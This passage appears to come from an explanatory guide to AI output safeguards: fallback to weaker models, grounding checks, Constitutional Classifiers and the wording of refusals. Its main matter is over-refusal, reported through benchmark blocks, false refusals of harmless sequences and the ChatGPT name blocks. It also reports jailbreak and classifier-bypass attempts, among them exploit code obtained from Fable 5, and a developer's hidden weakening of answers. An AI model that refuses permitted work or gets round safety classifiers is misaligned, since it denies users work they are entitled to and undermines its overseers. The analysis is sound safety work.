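A leak that the filter catches may also need investigating. If the draft contained another company's records, the controls on what the model may read had already failed. Nakrani would log that as a high-severity event even though the user saw nothing. If the model can still read the secret data, the filter has to catch it every time.

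### When to regenerate instead of refusing

Nakrani's rule is to redact a leak if possible and otherwise refuse. Regenerating the answer is often better when the secret had nothing to do with the request. If another customer's record got into an answer about returning a kettle, the system can remove that record from the model's context and generate a new answer. The customer gets a complete answer, and it can't repeat details the model no longer has.

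| Remedy | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole answer | No answer | Can reveal that the draft contained a secret |
| Regenerate without the secret | A new answer, sometimes a worse one | Fails if the answer depends on the secret or the model has memorized it |
| Same neutral reply | The same words, whatever the record contains | Also withholds harmless answers |
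| Treat as an incident | Whatever the system has already delivered | Can't take back a fact that nobody can change |

Regenerating is a mistake when the user asked for the secret itself. A model asked about a patient's HIV status without the patient's record may guess, and an invented diagnosis could do as much damage as a leaked real one, so the clinic should use the neutral reply. Regenerating also does little for memorized material, because the model can still recall a document after it is removed from the context. In Wen and Li's tests, three models identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees with web search switched off.

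The new answer needs checking too. A system prompt often contains restrictions as well as secrets, and the dummy prompt may omit those restrictions. A bank's assistant might protect its hidden instructions but start recommending shares, because the rule against financial advice was in the original prompt. The operator can copy the public rules into the dummy prompt and leave out only what is confidential. If the second answer also leaks, the system should stop trying and give the same neutral reply it uses for ordinary failures, so that the wording doesn't reveal the cause.

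## Degrade: answering with less

A system can answer with less by dropping claims that the evidence doesn't support, which suits an answer that is partly wrong. It can also pass the request to a less capable model, which suits a request where a correct answer could be dangerous and nothing in the text shows who is asking or why.

### Trimming unsupported claims

The evidence check in Nakrani's chain, also called a *grounding check*, splits the answer into claims, and a model scores how well the retrieved passages support each one. The system then removes claims that score below a threshold and adds a note about what it couldn't confirm.

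Suppose someone asks a library's assistant about borrowing. The draft says that members can take out ten books and renew them online, and that they pay 20p a day for late returns. The library's web page gives the same ten-book limit, sets the fine at 10p and doesn't mention renewals. In the terms of *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the ten-book limit is supported, the 20p fine is refuted, and the renewal claim is ungrounded, which means it may be true but the retrieved passages don't support it.

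The reader loses nothing if the filter deletes the incorrect fine, but deleting the renewal claim is riskier. The library may well allow online renewals, and a reader who sees no mention of them may assume she has to bring the books back. With a note such as "I couldn't confirm whether you can renew online", she knows what to look up.

The check also has to keep a claim together with its conditions. Suppose the draft says members can borrow DVDs, but only with an adult card, and the check finds support only for the first half. Cutting the second half would imply that children can borrow DVDs, so the system should remove the whole sentence.

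### How often grounding checks are wrong

A grounding check can catch most unsupported claims even though most of the claims it flags are supported. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests such a check on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Of 6,921 claims, 1,206 overlapped a marked passage, and the checker flagged 1,035 of them, or 86%. It also flagged 1,549 of the other 5,715 claims, or 27%, so only 40% of its flags were right. These figures are rough because the researchers could only approximately match claims to marked passages.

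A system that deleted every flagged claim would lose three good claims for every two bad ones it removed. That is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does more than 1.5 times as much damage as the loss of a good one. This is almost certainly true of advice about medicines, but it may not be true of restaurant suggestions, where a label beside the doubtful claim might be enough.

The result also depends on which checker the operator picks. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarizes Reddit posts. MiniCheck, a specialized checking model, found no support for 28.8% of the claims, while a language model acting as a judge found none for 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate of unsupported claims is unknown. An operator who runs two checkers could delete the claims that both flag and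 label the ones that only one flags.

A grounding check should require support for each claim, because a check that only looks for conflicts will miss invented statements. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of models with access to a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims in one test, but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The researchers had corrupted these claims by adding statements that the reference didn't mention, so nothing in it contradicted them.

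Citations make the problem harder, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a document that seems to agree. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the retrieved passages to remove the value the model remembered. In all 35 cases where the model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the remembered value anyway and cited a passage, the cited passage did not contain that value. When the model took its claim from the passages, the cited passage contained the value it gave 96.5% of the time. Yet the checker was barely better than guessing at telling claims from memory apart from claims taken from the passages, and on average it gave the claims from memory higher support scores.

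In that experiment, a plain search for the value would have caught what the checker missed. This search takes almost no compute and works well for prices, dates and doses, although it would wrongly flag "a month" where the document has "30 days".

Requiring stronger evidence reduces errors but leaves the user with less information. *FactReview* (2026) presents a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. Moving from its lenient setting to its standard one cut the rate of false support from 10.4% to 6.8%, but coverage also fell from 84.7% to 77.6% because the stricter setting leaves more claims unverified.

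The number of verified claims the user receives is a better measure of a trimming system than the share of claims that survive. A model can raise that share by making fewer claims, so operators who tune for it can end up with worse answers. With one of the models in *VERITYGATE* (2026), 19.7% of claims survived in a grounded version of the system, compared with 26.1% in an ungrounded one. But the grounded version delivered more verified claims per answer (1.60 against 1.29) because it wrote more claims to begin with.

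### Handing the request to a weaker model

Trimming doesn't help when every claim in an answer is correct and the answer is dangerous because it would work. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved organizations can use. Fable, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user saw a notice.

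Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check the user's latest message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results, connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. A lawyer who uploads a patent on a toxin could lose access to Fable without mentioning biology. The classifiers can also flag what Fable writes, so the system filters both requests and outputs.

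Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, while someone who used it to plan holidays might never have seen one.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who build on Claude by default receive a refusal as a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". To get an answer from another model, the developer has to ask for a fallback in the request, and can either let Anthropic choose the model or name up to three.

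Developers can easily leave the fallback setting out of some requests. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that retry buttons and subagents (helper models that work on part of a task) often build their own requests without it. In an application with several agents, one might get its answer from Opus, another might get its answer from Fable, and a third might get no answer. A fallback also needs spare capacity on the weaker model. If that model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

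The switch lasts longer than one answer. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. For developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false positive can lower the quality of an afternoon's work. An operator who estimates the lost value, u, from single answers will put it too low.

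### Why a weaker model limits the harm

Anthropic's argument depends on *uplift*, the help a model gives that a person couldn't have got elsewhere. The same request can come from someone making a medicine or someone making a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't determine the user's purpose from a question about those compounds.

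If the system falls back from Fable to Opus, it doesn't have to determine whether the user is an attacker or an honest researcher. If Opus lacks the abilities that make Fable dangerous, an attacker gets little that an already public model wouldn't have provided. An honest researcher still gets an answer, though a worse one.

Suppose the weaker model leaves 5% of the harm (r = 0.05) and destroys 10% of the value (u = 0.1), and that a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a lost good one. Under the cost rule, a system that can only pass or refuse should refuse once the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. Falling back to the weaker model does less damage than passing once that chance is above about 0.01%, so the operator can act on requests that are about a tenth as likely to be harmful.

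In the same example, refusing is the best choice above about 1.8%. Anthropic's system has a second layer for such cases, because Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request. The company has long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its models.

There is some evidence that the fallback holds Fable to the weaker model's level. Anthropic's safety document *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers detect the tasks and pass them to Opus 4.8. The fallback helps only when the classifiers detect the request. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that switches off all the safeguards, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

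Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code.

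Anthropic takes this as proof that the bypass exposed no special ability. But if Opus can do the same work, handing these requests to Opus reduces the harm only if Opus refuses them. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. For these requests, users get lower-quality answers and the direct gain in safety is small. Any larger benefit has to come from keeping attackers further away from requests that only Fable could fulfil.

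### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls these requests the *safety margin*. Cybersecurity requests range from harmless ones, such as fixing a bug, through ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, to harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers are meant to block the harmful requests, the ambiguous ones and the harmless ones that are closest to ambiguous.

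The margin gives the classifier room for error. If it slightly misjudges a request near the edge, it will probably let through something harmless. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user just past the edge only lets through requests that were probably safe. A stronger jailbreak can still get harmful requests through. Fable's margin was much wider than the margin at any earlier Anthropic launch.

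People whose ordinary work falls inside the margin get answers from the fallback model. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Fable now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

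The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not the new classifier's accuracy. If 100 biology requests fell back before the update, about 15 would now. The other 85 were false positives by Anthropic's new standard, provided that the new classifier doesn't miss more harmful requests than the old one did. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous and dual-use research, but it published no rate of missed detections with the update, so outsiders can't check whether more harmful requests now get through.

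Anthropic defends the wide margin at launch by arguing that the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier. Launching early gave programmers and lawyers a better model sooner, while biologists got the old model with a notice, which is roughly what they would have had if Anthropic had waited.

### Rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Later Opus models became capable enough to need fallbacks of their own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets different rules for each kind of risk.

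| Flagged request | On Opus 5 | On Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology or molecular design | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier model development, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
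| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Which model is safe to fall back on depends on the subject. Opus 5 can take over biology requests from Opus 5.5, but its own riskiest cybersecurity requests have to go to Opus 4.8. A developer that relies on fallbacks must therefore keep older models running and measure each one's abilities in each field.

Anthropic says it responds to attempts to extract reasoning with an outright block, but doesn't explain why it treats them differently. One possible reason is that Opus 4.8's reasoning would also help someone train a competing model, so switching models wouldn't remove the harm. But when Fable launched, Anthropic sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8, which counts against this explanation.

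Developers can trigger this block by accident if they ask for the model's reasoning in a field of a structured record. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation of the answer instead. Users can still ask Claude why it did something.

### Weakening answers without telling users

Fable originally had a fourth safeguard for requests about frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large models. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and making small adjustments to the model itself.

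Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original system card's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still have been large. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic, at least 30% of the requests from the affected ones would have received weakened answers. The share would be lower if those organizations were heavy users, as AI developers tend to be. The revised section on these safeguards gives no traffic estimate.

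Researchers noticed the passage within hours and objected. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune that Anthropic had apologized and would make the safeguard visible (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, as in the other areas.

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company could aim an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

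The critics had two complaints, one about secrecy and the other about power. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

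Making the safeguard visible addresses the first complaint but not the second. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz thinks the company has legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits.

Anthropic's point about probing is partly right. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the wording failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. But people who train large models test code by running it, and they can send the same request to another company's model and compare the results. Secrecy would have slowed these intended targets for a while, but it was more likely to fool honest users, who had no reason to check.

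Silence also makes each false positive worse, because users who don't know about the intervention can't respond to it by rewording the request, using another tool or complaining. The developer then loses complaints that would help it fix the classifier. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't have confirmed that false positives were rare, and anyone comparing models couldn't have told whether a poor score on training code came from the model or from the hidden limits.

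A weakened answer that looks complete can do more damage than no answer. An engineer might spend a week training a model with a poor script before finding the fault. This puts u above 1 in the cost rule, so the rule would never select secret weakening, however much harm it prevented.

Anthropic's later experience further weakens the case for secrecy. By September 2026, the company counted frontier model development among the categories where it measured few false positives, even though the safeguard was now visible. It also discouraged probing openly, by charging for refused requests in those categories even when the model had written nothing. Attackers therefore pay for every failed wording, though honest developers also pay for false positives.

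### How OpenAI restricts cybersecurity requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers detect signs of suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. When the rerouting began, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed users a notice of the switch. Notices in other products were due within days.

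In many cases OpenAI judged the whole account, and a flagged user had to join a verification programme to get the stronger model back. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests. Judging the account can catch someone who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests, but a security engineer whose work looked suspicious for one afternoon may get weaker answers to everything else.

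When developers call its most capable cybersecurity models directly, OpenAI responds to suspicious activity by restricting access instead of switching to a weaker model. *Cybersecurity checks* states that if the activity passes a threshold, the developer may temporarily lose access, and requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The restriction lasts seven days unless the developer appeals successfully. If a company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole company because of one person's activity.

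OpenAI also trained a third approach into GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk. These users keep the strongest model, but it answers fewer of their requests. The overview doesn't mention telling them about this. If OpenAI doesn't, they will see the refusals without learning that other people get answers to the same questions. Part of the critics' objection to Fable's hidden limits would then apply here too.

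### Verified access for people the filter gets wrong

A better classifier can't remove every false positive, because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request. Both companies therefore let some users prove who they are, and relax the safeguards for those who do.

The cost rule shows why this works. Suppose 1 in 500 people who send a certain request means harm. With the illustrative numbers used for Fable, the system should hand the request to a weaker model. If only 1 in 50,000 verified users who send the same request means harm, the system should let the strongest model answer those users.

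Anthropic runs one verification programme for defensive cybersecurity and another for life-science organizations, and a small group of partners can use Mythos 5 itself. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI's overview describes Blue as the level for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and is open only to approved organizations.

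The two levels exist partly because OpenAI has two kinds of safeguard to relax. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Blue access removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, but the model itself still refuses some requests, such as testing the security of live systems. OpenAI can switch off a filter for one customer, but to reduce the refusals it had trained into the model, it built a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers at the Red level.

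Verification makes an account more valuable to steal. OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, and its newer models keep their usual safeguards until the user turns on the reduced ones. Companies can't use Daybreak in products for their own customers, because OpenAI hasn't verified those customers. Students and amateur researchers may also find it hard to qualify, even if their work is harmless.

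Verified users tend to get reduced restrictions on older models before the newest ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to Blue users after an initial group of testers, but the later overview still reserves Astra's reduced refusals for Red. Anthropic likewise keeps Opus 5.5 out of its cybersecurity programme, so a verified defender who wants fewer restrictions has to use Opus 5.

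## Refuse: withholding the whole answer

The system has to withhold the whole answer when a weaker model's answer would also be dangerous and trimming the original would either leave the harm in or remove everything worth reading. Refusing removes all the harmful content, but when the filter is wrong, the user loses a useful answer.

### Refusals, blocks and errors

A user who gets no answer can't always tell whether the model declined in its own words, a filter blocked the answer, or something broke. The program that sent the request needs to handle each case differently. The table shows how these cases usually appear to a developer who uses Claude. Its first three rows follow Anthropic's documentation.

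| What happened | What the program receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Ordinary text | Show the text, or reword a harmless request |
| A filter blocked the request or answer | A success code, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping | Change the request or try another model |
| The request failed a validation check | Error code 400 | Correct the request |
| The server was overloaded or the connection dropped | A different error, or no reply | Wait, then retry a few times |

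A program that treats every missing answer as a dropped connection will resend a refused request. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again, so a program with no retry limit could keep resending indefinitely. This can also be expensive, because Anthropic charges for some refusals.

The opposite mistake is to treat every response with a success code as an answer. An online shop that uses a model to translate product descriptions could then publish "I can't help with that request" as the description of a kitchen knife. Nobody gets an error message, so the shop may not find out until a customer complains.

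The labels aren't fully consistent. Anthropic's page on streaming lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text, but its billing guide for Fable 5 says they can also carry the "refusal" label. The guide tells developers to check a second field to see which classifier blocked the request. Error code 400 also covers copyright checks, so what looks like a technical fault may be a policy decision. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records a Claude refusal as "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Anyone comparing logs from several tools has to match these labels first.

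The source of a refusal also determines who can fix it. An operator can often adjust a filter's threshold, but a model's own refusals come largely from its training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small models on refusals that opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason. Llama 3.1 8B then answered only 39% and 41% of the questions in two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous (the paper's example is "How do I blow up a balloon?"). When the researchers removed the apology from the training refusals and kept the reason, the model answered 71% and 60%.

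The change left the model's compliance with one set of harmful requests at 2%, but raised it from 2% to 6% on the other. Kim and Kim consider the two versions comparably safe, which is reasonable for mild harms but less so for severe ones.

### When no part of the answer can be saved

Refusing makes sense when the useful part of an answer is also the harmful part. Suppose someone asks for a program that secretly copies another person's messages, and the draft answer is working code. If the filter deletes half of the code, a security tester with permission to run the program gets one that doesn't work, so u might be 0.95. An attacker may be able to write the missing half with another tool, so r might be 0.4. The sum is 1.35, which is above the limit of 1 for a partial disposition.

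Even if half the code were half as useful to everyone, r + u would equal 1 and the cut would achieve nothing. Redaction helps only when the harm is concentrated in words the honest reader doesn't need.

A high r + u rules out that partial disposition, but it doesn't determine whether to refuse or pass. With H at 10, the system should still pass an answer with a 5% chance of being harmful. Refusing can also be the best choice even when a good partial disposition exists, if the chance of harm is high enough.

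The designer also has to estimate r and u separately for each option. Redaction may fail on an answer where substituting a weaker model's answer or rewriting it as a safe-completion would work. Refusal is the right default only when redaction, degradation and safe-completion all fail, or when the chance and severity of harm are so great that the remaining risk is still too high.

### Constitutional Classifiers

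Blocking is easiest to defend for answers that help someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands. H is enormous, and the detail that makes such an answer useful is usually what makes it dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against these answers. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model uses the list to write thousands of harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

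*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. After each word or part of a word, the answer classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the stream when the estimate passed a threshold.

An early prototype was very hard to defeat, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The table shows how the drawbacks changed from there to the successor that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents.

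| System | Weapons covered | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% | Higher than the improved version's |
| Improved version (2025) | Chemical only | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Successor (2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 0.05% | About 1% |

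The successor uses less compute because it rarely runs its larger classifier. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange with almost no added compute. It sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores and refuses fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged exchanges. An oversensitive probe is acceptable because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

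Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which overstates the new design's progress. The 0.38% figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of only 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues included a previous-generation system in their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed at least eight times as much computing.

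The false-positive rate depends on the subject as well as the filter's design. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader list of weapons, the rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. They found that false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so an average over all users is a poor guide to what a chemist will experience.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the filter recorded its decisions alongside the live service. It is the share of all queries the filter would have refused, so it may include correct refusals. It doesn't cover newer models such as Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a much wider safety margin.

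Despite these drawbacks, the filters stop most attacks. In automated tests, the improved 2025 version cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a later bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on its successor and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and a determined group might try for longer than a bounty hunter.

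Suppose 1 query in 10 million would otherwise get real help with a mass-casualty weapon, and the filter stops 95% of those. If it refuses 0.05% of traffic, it withholds about 5,300 other answers for each dangerous one it stops. Blocking has the lower expected loss if H is more than about 5,300 times B, and few people would put the ratio lower than that for such a weapon. A filter that withheld as many answers to stop one insult would be very hard to justify.

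In the first round of testing, a mistake in the software around the classifiers let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Even a correct flag has no effect until the application acts on it, so operators need to test that step as well as the classifiers' accuracy.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's list of affected models shows that by autumn 2026, blocking classifiers also covered Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5. Their false positives therefore also affect people who did not choose a frontier model.

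### When filters block harmless work

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles, most of them hidden in invented documents such as shipping receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from answering 585 of the 600, and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. On the remaining 14, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

Eisner concludes that the filter acted on the text of the puzzles. These blocks are therefore not evidence of how well output filters judge answers, and a system that blocks at this stage has no answer to redact or trim. The user's experience is the same either way, however. A document-reading service built on Fable 5.1 would have failed on 97.5% of these documents, none of which contained a dangerous request.

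Refusals depended heavily on wording. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but only 56 of the other 480. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600, so a fallback to Haiku could have answered every blocked puzzle, although it scored only 0.68 on average. Eisner's tally doesn't break the blocks down by policy category, so their cause is unknown. The 14 puzzles that got through may be unrepresentative, so they don't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the rest.

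The benchmark also shows that refusals can distort a measurement. Fable 5.1 scores 0.023, the lowest of the models, when its blocked attempts are counted as failures. Eisner reports the number of blocked attempts separately and treats the low score as a lower bound. He also separates out attempts lost to technical failures, which are worth retrying, unlike blocked ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had 157 of these.

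A similar problem affects safety tests. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins but also with 38% of the harmless sequences. The model looks like a fairly good detector if refusals count as spotting a hazard, but leaving them out changes the measured detection rate by a factor of ten or so. Under either method, refusing that many harmless sequences is a failure for a laboratory that wants its sequences screened.

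### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. It displayed a message that it was unable to produce a response, or that there had been an error. People soon found a handful of other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, which he had actually helped expose.

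OpenAI told reporters in early December that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. It also said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but it wouldn't explain how the tool worked. ChatGPT could soon write "David Mayer", but several of the other names still ended the answer. OpenAI never publicly tied those names to particular complaints, so that explanation is plausible but remains an inference.

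Masking the name would have been narrower but wouldn't always have worked. If a user asks what Brian Hood is known for, "[NAME] went to prison for bribery" defames him just as badly. The problem is the claim, so the system should either check it against reliable sources or say it can't answer questions about this person.

Most answers that contain one of these names don't need even that. A teacher who asks for a seating plan for a class that includes a David Mayer should get one. Many people share the name, so it is very weak evidence of harm on its own, and the filter could pass the answer unless the request was about the person who complained.

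OpenAI may have had a practical reason for the crude version. A search for an exact name takes almost no computing and can stop a stream at once, whereas a filter that judges the claim has to wait for the rest of the sentence. OpenAI could have given such a filter time by holding back a sentence or two whenever a listed name appeared. The error message made matters worse by encouraging people to retry a request that would always fail.

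### How people judge a refusal

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States and had each person rate eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each exchange, participants read a motive to imagine as their own. When the request was for classic jokes, the harmless motive was to compile a coffee-table book and the malicious one was to find jokes to use against particular groups.

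The chatbot either answered in full or refused in one of four ways. It could decline without a reason, decline with a reason, decline and point to a safer topic, or give a vague answer without disclosing that it was withholding anything. The researchers call the last *partial compliance*. The table shows how much each refusal changed ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with a full answer.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
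|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Satisfaction averaged about 5.5 for full answers and about 2 for refusals that gave no reason. Adding a reason raised it by around three-quarters of a point, and a general reason needn't reveal anything dangerous.

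Response style accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was, and the user's motive accounted for less than 0.1%. Satisfaction depended most on whether the response matched what people expected (an effect size of 0.73 out of 1). But people who have just rated a reply as what they expected are likely to say they are satisfied with it, so this may be weak evidence about what causes satisfaction.

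Based on the summed coefficients in the researchers' most detailed model, people with a malicious motive who got a full answer were only about 0.3 points less satisfied than people with a harmless motive. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to safety, since the response people liked best would also help an attacker most.

Partial compliance scored well on satisfaction, but the study didn't measure what a malicious user could do with the vague answers. The researchers chose mild questions and screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful. The ratings can therefore help estimate u in the cost rule, but not r. If a bare refusal destroys all of an answer's value, the satisfaction scores suggest that partial compliance destroys about 41%. It would then be worth using only if it left less than 59% of the harm, which would need a separate test.

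The vague answers were meant to look cooperative, and participants rated them as more transparent than an open refusal with a reason. Someone who mistakes such an answer for a complete one and acts on it may later disagree. People objected to Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable for the same kind of concealment. Zheng and colleagues note that participants were only role-playing, in single exchanges, and that people in other countries might react differently.

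### GOV.UK Chat

The wording of a block matters more in public services, because they have to explain themselves to people who can't use another provider. *Output guardrails* (2024) sets out the first design by the team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for questions about British government services. Testers had deliberately provoked bad answers, and the developers didn't think better instructions to the model would prevent all of them, so they added a check on each answer after the model had written it.

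OpenAI's GPT-4o runs the check in a single call, using one long prompt that combines the tests for different faults. The team considered a separate call for each test, which would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive. The combined prompt was accurate in the team's own trials, though they recognized that such a complex prompt might fail. The team also put off deciding which tests should take priority.

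If the check finds any fault, even one unsuitable sentence, the system withholds the whole answer and shows the user a general message that the answer has triggered a guardrail. The team considered naming the test that had failed but chose the simpler message to meet the deadline for a live pilot.

The developers worried most about false positives, which they expected to restrict what the service could do. They accepted missed detections for now because the pilot was closed to the public. Those priorities are sensible for a small trial, but they reverse once the service is public and an uncaught answer might misinform thousands of people about their benefits.

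The general message resembles the bare refusals that participants in the American study liked least. A person asking about a late tax return can't tell from it whether to reword the question, look up the official page or phone someone. One option the team considered even said the user had failed a guardrail, when the model's answer had failed. A message such as "We couldn't produce a reliable answer to this question" would be more accurate, and a link to the relevant page would give the person a next step.

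## Safe-complete: answering only the safe part

A safe-completion gives the user the harmless part of an answer that a refusal would withhold. It works best when honest users can manage without the harmful detail. For example, a driver who asks how thieves steal cars can learn which habits make theft easy without learning how to defeat a particular lock.

OpenAI began training models to do this with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

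### How the training works

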